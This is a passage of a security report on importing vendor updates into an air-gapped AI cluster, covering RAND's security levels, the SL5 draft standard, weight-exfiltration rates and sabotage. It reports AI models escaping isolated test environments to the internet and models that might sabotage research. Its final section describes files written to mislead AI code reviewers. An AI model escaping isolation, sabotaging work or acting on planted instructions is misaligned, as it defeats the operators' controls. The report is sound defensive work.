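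| Unexplained media | Drives found or detected that are not on the register | Staff are using their own drives, or someone is attacking |
| Failed hash checks | Failures for every 1,000 files received | Worn discs, a faulty copying process or tampering |

The first measure should count from the day the vendor publishes the patch. Counting from the day the bundle arrives would leave out the wait for the courier. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest reporting the average, the median and the share of machines patched by their deadline, with separate figures for more and less important machines. Comparing the average with the median can reveal a forgotten machine. If nine machines receive a patch after 10 days and a tenth after 200, the median is 10 days and the average is 29.

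Exceptions and unexplained media are best interpreted together. If the share of exceptions falls while unregistered drives turn up more often, staff may have stopped asking for permission. Similarly, a lack of failed hash checks may mean that the check isn't running, so a site that has never recorded a failure should test it by putting a deliberately altered file into a bundle.

### Why staff go round slow procedures

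The reviews that Gates ordered found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media, but those units had practical reasons for using it. A military source quoted by UPI (2010) said that the Air Force's version of the ban would make troops' jobs harder because classified computers were often disconnected. The same source complained, in Defense One's *Air Force bans use of removable media, under threat of court martial* (2010), that commanders who had asked for houses were "taking away our hammers". The Air Force acknowledged in its order that users would have difficulty moving data they needed for operations, according to SlashGear's *US Military Force Removable Media Lock-Down To Prevent WikiLeaks Sequel*.

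People who bypass a procedure save time immediately, while the risk falls on the whole network and usually causes no harm. An administrator who needs a driver tonight to restore a failed server, but whose next bundle arrives on Monday, has a strong reason to use a USB stick. Sedgewick and colleagues expect people to bypass allow-listing too, and warn that some users will get round any control that is easy to bypass.

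Souppaya and Scarfone note that organisations often postpone routine patches, and that an emergency patch then takes longer because staff must first install the earlier patches it depends on. On an isolated network, those earlier patches may not have crossed the air gap yet.

An emergency route that keeps the quick checks and shortens the slow ones is better than more prohibitions. Hashing 200 GB at 500 MB a second takes about seven minutes, so skipping it saves little time. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the courier, the approver and the first group of machines. The emergency route therefore needs an approver on call at night and at weekends, when staff are most likely to give up on it and use their own drives.

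## Vendor updates for an offline AI cluster

An AI cluster is a group of servers that train or run an AI model together, using chips called accelerators that are built for the arithmetic such models need. Its most valuable contents are the model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training. RAND, an American policy research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

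Operators can make model weights harder to steal by cutting a cluster off from outside networks. A model that serves outside customers needs a connection, so RAND expected isolation to suit training and some research. The isolated cluster still needs software from outside, and some of that software runs right next to the weights.

### What the cluster imports

The table breaks down an example 200 GB bundle. The figure for cluster software comes from Red Hat and covers one release of its container platform. The other sizes are assumptions, and a real cluster's bundle depends on what its staff choose to mirror.

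| Import | What it does | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system patches | Repair the Linux system on each server | 60 GB |
| Cluster software | Starts and manages containers across the servers | 12 GB |
| Accelerator drivers, firmware and libraries | Let programs use the accelerators | 8 GB |
| Ten container images | Package training programs with everything they need | 100 GB |
| Python packages | Supply ready-made code for research | 20 GB |

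Linux distributions publish security fixes on most working days, while accelerator makers issue new drivers several times a year. Researchers may want a new Python package at any time, so packages are the hardest imports to fit into a fixed schedule.

Python packages are also the hardest to vouch for, because each one relies on others. RAND thought that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because of their many dependencies. In 2024 attackers flooded PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, with malicious packages whose names resembled genuine ones, and PyPI briefly stopped accepting new accounts and projects in response.

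An offline mirror can hold packages that staff have checked. A live package proxy is no substitute, because it can give the cluster a path to the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested in an isolated environment reached the open internet through one.

Training data can be far larger than the software. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB. Ten terabytes would fill 400 single-layer Blu-ray discs but cross an inward data diode in about 28 hours at 0.8 gigabits per second. An operator who needs a diode for data can send updates through it too.

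### Who runs AI in isolation

Developers' public statements mostly describe partial isolation. Campus Technology reports that after the July incident, OpenAI said it was strengthening the controls that separate its riskier workloads from the internet and would test its Astra model in isolated environments with restricted network access. These measures reduce what a program can reach, but they do not create an air gap if the machines stay connected to other company networks.

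The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice at frontier AI developers falls short of RAND's highest security level. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said some model weights were still on researchers' own laptops, though this was becoming less common. Classified government networks are more clearly isolated, but the evidence that their users run AI models comes from a supplier, Sonatype.

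An operator should also test that the isolation works. Anthropic found three incidents in which a configuration problem let its models reach the internet during security tests that were supposed to be offline. RAND recommended installing software that repeatedly tries to contact an outside address from inside the protected system. If it succeeds, staff can learn about the hole before an attacker uses it.

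### RAND's five security levels

The term SL5, for Security Level 5, comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five levels by the strength of the attacker that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure that affects updates |
|---|---|---|
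| SL1 | Amateurs | Check a program's reputation before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Install critical updates on production systems within seven days |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Run only reviewed applications, with a record of how each was built |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use software written in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

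The seven-day rule at SL3 is hard for an isolated cluster to meet. SL5 includes the rule too, so an operator aiming for SL5 needs a faster route for critical patches than a quarterly transfer.

The build record required at SL4 gives limited protection against a compromised supplier. RAND warned that the scheme it chose, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), does not cover a program's dependencies and cannot rule out tampering with the source code.

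RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It has since applied similar levels to the research ideas behind AI models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which warns that the top levels could require isolated facilities and compartmentalised supply chains, and that some measures might take years of preparation and government support.

### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level, SL5, into draft requirements for the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit project includes security engineers from AI companies and aims to enable those companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years, and up to $1 billion, on one operation.

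The draft is dated March 2026. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was last updated on 4 June and is still version 0.1, with 43 controls. Its *Security Architecture Overview* and *Open Questions* match the March text.

The design has an outer network, the SL5 Network, with no connection to any external network. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", which contain the weights and the machines that use them. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but each has a live, speed-limited link to the SL5 Network, so only the SL5 Network is air-gapped in the strict sense.

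Five of the draft's rules matter most for updates:

- Everything from outside first enters a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems, and stays there until automated screening has passed it.
- People review items that the screening has quarantined.
- Inside an enclave, only software that the operator has tested and signed may run, and staff may not write code interactively.
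- Accelerators accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which they check with keys built into the hardware.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

The draft's summary suggests that people review all incoming data, but the detailed control covers only quarantined items and lets the operator review a sample of them. A malicious driver that passed the software screening could therefore cross without anyone examining it.

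Rules for the outer network are looser because researchers need to experiment, and AI models are expected to write and run experiments too. Code there can run without full human review if it stays in a confined environment. A researcher could therefore get a new Python package quickly in the outer network, but the same package would need testing and a signature before it entered an enclave.

### How far the draft covers software suppliers

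Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings, hardware and staff, which take the longest to prepare. Their supply-chain controls therefore deal mainly with counterfeit parts, tampering and physical inspection, including radiographic examination of components. Some controls go further, for example by requiring operators to keep an inventory of all their suppliers, assess those suppliers continuously, and keep the source code and build scripts of any critical component they develop themselves.

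The gap is clearest in the rule for enclave software, which requires testing that matches the threat from a nation state and refers the reader to a control on developer testing. The draft's guidance on that control lists counterfeit detection, component origin, configuration settings and physical inspection, and leaves the rest to a NIST guide. The general NIST text printed beside it mentions code review and analysis of compiled programs, but the draft does not specify how much of either is enough for a driver.

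The firmware rule also has a gap. It does not cover a version's age, so it would not by itself stop a rollback.

RAND's report is more specific than the draft about software in places, and the draft's controls are meant to be applied alongside many existing ones. Later versions of the draft may fill the gap, since the task force has a working group on software security. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme by RAND researcher Nevo, lists software security as a need separate from hardware. Until the gap is filled, operators need to supply their own procedure for vendor updates.

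### One quarterly update

Suppose the example bundle contains 10,000 files and the operator already has an inward diode, rated at 1 gigabit per second, for training data. The update could go through the five tasks as follows:

1. **Choosing the crossing, day 1.** The cluster's administrators request named versions by telephone. The security officer approves the diode for the whole bundle and signs the request.
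2. **Authenticating, days 1 to 15.** The download takes 27 minutes at full speed, and computing the hashes takes seven. Staff verify the vendors' signatures, then hold the files for two weeks and watch for public warnings. On day 15 a second person repeats the checks on another machine and signs the manifest.
3. **Scanning, day 15.** Each of 20 antivirus engines needs 33 minutes to read 200 GB at 100 MB per second. With four running at a time, the scan takes just under three hours. A reviewer signs for every alarm that staff dismiss.
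4. **Testing and releasing, days 15 to 30.** The diode sends the bundle twice, in 67 minutes, and a staging host on the isolated side checks the manifest and signatures again. Staff run the update for a week on test servers with the same accelerators, then for five days on one working server of each type. The release manager and the person responsible for the weights both approve the full release, and the operator's own key signs whatever will run near the weights.
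5. **Controlling the return path, from day 15.** Staff on the isolated side confirm the manifest's sequence number by telephone. No media leaves, and two people must approve any diagnostic file before it does.

The scanning station can apply stricter rules to some files than to others. Suppose 50 of the files are drivers, firmware and other software with deep access to the machines. If the station stops any of these when one engine flags it, but stops other files only when two engines agree, staff should expect about three false alarms in total. This assumes, as before, that each engine wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean files.

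The computers work for only about five hours of the month. The rest is deliberate waiting, so faster equipment would make little difference. Including the average six-week wait for the next quarterly request, a patch takes about 75 days to reach every server, or about four months in the worst case.

A critical patch needs a shorter version of the same procedure to meet RAND's seven-day limit. A 1 GB driver crosses the diode in seconds. Staff could check and scan it on day 1, test it until day 4, run it on a few working servers for a day and finish by day 7. This schedule skips the two-week hold, so it loses the chance that someone elsewhere will discover a poisoned release first.

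Staff therefore have to decide which patches should take the short route. Patches for the programs that open incoming files on the staging host should come first, because outside material reaches those programs directly. A flaw that only a program already on the cluster can exploit is normally less urgent, but it becomes more urgent if AI models write and run their own code there, as the SL5 draft expects.

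An update may have to wait until a training job finishes, because a large job uses many servers at once and operators will usually want the same driver on all of them. For a critical patch, staff can save the job's progress, update the servers and resume.

### Old routes and a poisoned driver

Most of the ways in which Agent.btz and Stuxnet spread would fail against this procedure.

| Route | What stops it |
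|---|---|
| Agent.btz or Stuxnet on a USB drive | Updates arrive by diode, so staff can block the USB ports |
| Agent.btz's log file, carried out on a drive | No writable media returns to the connected side |
| Stuxnet inside a supplier's project files | The allow-list blocks unapproved programs, though an altered configuration file could still pass |
| Stuxnet's drivers, signed with stolen certificates | The drivers are not on the manifest or the allow-list, even though their signatures are valid |
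| A contractor's infected laptop | Staff escort visitors and keep outside devices away from the cluster |
| A recruited insider | Two people must approve each release, which helps unless both are compromised |

RAND recommended removing USB ports from systems that store weights, or filling the ports with epoxy, and banning phones, laptops and memory sticks nearby. Under the SL5 draft, a vendor's engineer may enter the protected area only if continuously escorted by the most thoroughly vetted staff. That would make the contractor route that Langner described much harder to use.

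If attackers tampered with a driver inside the accelerator maker before the company signed it, the driver would pass the signature, hash and manifest checks, as the 3CX installer would have.

The remaining steps might not catch it either, since scanners can miss new malware and a week of testing would have been too short to expose the SolarWinds backdoor. The operator would then add its own signature to the driver and put it on the allow-list, and the enclave's accelerators and servers would accept it as approved code.

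Operators can still limit what a poisoned driver could do once installed. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that prevent the server they sit in from reading the weights, even if an attacker fully controls it. This would restrict the driver, which runs on the server. But firmware runs on the accelerator itself, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that whoever controls the firmware can turn the protection off.

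Current accelerators do not fully provide this protection. According to the draft, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the server's main processor. RAND's SL4 also calls for auditing the source code behind all hardware, and RAND's researchers named accelerators and network cards as a particularly large gap. An operator that depends on one maker's chips cannot easily switch suppliers.

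### How long stealing the weights would take

A poisoned driver built to steal a model's weights has to send out a great deal of data. The time needed to send a 2 TB model, or 16 trillion bits, depends on the speed of the outgoing link. RAND advised defenders to assume that a useful copy of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the full file, because thieves could store each number less precisely or take only part of the model. The last column uses that assumption.

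| Outgoing route | All 2 TB | The useful 200 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s network link | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 Mb/s link | 185 days | 19 days |
| 64 kb/s link | 8 years | 9 to 10 months |
| RAND's SL4 cap, 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| RAND's SL5 limit, 50 GB a month | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |
| One external disk at 200 MB/s | Under 3 hours | 17 minutes |

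The SL4 cap applies to network links. An operator who accepts RAND's discount would base the cap on the smaller figure, which gives 10 GB a year, or about 2.5 kb/s.

The SL5 limit applies to data that staff take out of an isolated network after several people have approved it. For a 2 TB model it allows 600 GB a year, or 30 per cent of the weights, so it protects a model this large only if the reviewers can tell what they are approving. RAND also wanted each outgoing device to hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. That is 20 GB for this model, which rules out a single-layer Blu-ray disc but allows a DVD.

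RAND's report describes one of its lower limits, 400 KB an hour, as about 100 bits per second, but it is actually nearly 900. At either rate, transferring 2 TB would take centuries.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such caps were extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The harm depends on how much data has to leave the cluster. If a model's answers take about four bytes for each token (a word or part of a word), a 64 kb/s link carries 2,000 tokens a second, enough for about 65 people who each receive 30 tokens a second. A 1 Mb/s link would serve about 1,000 people. A small research team could work under the 64 kb/s cap, but a large company using the model internally could not.

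Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending less, for example by passing on the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning. They have not yet set a figure for the cap, and the SL5 Task Force still lists it as an open question.

Limiting the speed of an enclave's link does not protect model weights if someone can carry them out on a disk. The SL5 draft requires encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the link, such as moving a model between sites, so disks containing all the weights may legitimately exist. Their safety depends on who holds the keys and who watches the courier. The draft requires two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group.

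Crash dumps create a similar risk. If a server has eight accelerators with 192 GB of memory each, a full copy of that memory is about 1.5 TB, more than three quarters the size of the example model. An engineer who sends that copy to the vendor to diagnose a driver fault could be sending most of the weights. Reproducing the fault on the test system with a small model avoids this. Staff should also destroy failed disks, even if the vendor wants them back under warranty.

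### Sabotage needs no way out

Caps on outbound data do nothing against attackers who want to ruin a model instead of stealing it. RAND studied only theft and left attacks on a model's integrity out of scope. The SL5 draft covers these attacks and lists poisoned inputs and AI models that might sabotage research as threats, but this version has no measures designed specifically for such models.

Destroying files is the simplest form of sabotage. *Protecting the AI Supply Chain From a Growing Wave of Attacks* describes Jadepuffer, a ransomware attack discovered in July 2026 that exploited software widely used to develop and run AI systems and let the attackers destroy a trained model. A malicious update could similarly delete files on an isolated cluster without commands from outside.

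Backups protect against deletion, but each one gives an attacker another copy of the weights to steal. Saving a 2 TB copy every day of a month-long training job would take about 60 TB. An operator might keep only a few, encrypted, inside the same protected area, on storage that the training servers can write to but not erase.

A driver altered to make small errors could weaken a model without causing an obvious fault, much as operators at the plant Stuxnet attacked saw normal readings while their equipment failed. Staff can check for this by running the same short training job on the old and new drivers and comparing the results. Legitimate updates also change how numbers are rounded, so staff have to allow some difference, and small errors could go undetected within it.

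A test on a few servers would also miss code that acts only during a very large job, so staff can repeat the comparison on the full cluster before the next long job. An hour of the full cluster's time is expensive, but discovering the fault after a month of training would cost much more.

### Text and code that mislead AI reviewers

People cannot read everything in a large update. If a quarterly bundle changes two million lines of code and a reviewer reads 500 lines an hour, the review takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Operators therefore have a strong reason to use a language model to look for suspicious changes.

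An AI reviewer introduces a new weakness because text inside a file can influence its verdict. A language model cannot reliably separate the material it is examining from the instructions it should follow. Thiergart and colleagues list inputs designed to compromise AI code review among the threats that external data can carry. They treat these inputs as malicious code, even when the inputs are ordinary text that no computer would run.

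The draft requires screening of everything a model might read, including code, configuration files, images and sound. It also calls for operators to keep samples of what they catch and a record of which detector version screened each item, so that staff can rescan old imports when detection improves. The draft acknowledges that today's best detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and the task force lists reliable detection as an open question.

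An operator can reduce the harm from a fooled AI reviewer by limiting its authority. If the reviewer can raise alarms but never dismiss them, attackers who fool it are no better off than if it weren't there, because the signature checks, scans and tests still apply. But if its approval lets an update skip human review or a week of testing, attackers have a reason to fool it. The reviewer only has to report what it finds, so it needs no network access or ability to change files.

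Staff can also have the model review the code twice, once as delivered and once with the comments removed. Comments do not affect how a program runs, so if the model's verdict changes without them, a person should review the code. This works for Python packages, which arrive mostly as readable text, but much less well for drivers and firmware, which usually arrive compiled.

Manuals, release notes and package descriptions stay on the isolated network after the crossing, where AI models that write code may read them months later and act on anything misleading in them. Malware scanners are not built to detect misleading text. Staff can leave out documents that nobody has requested, and keep the rest where people can read them but the coding models cannot.
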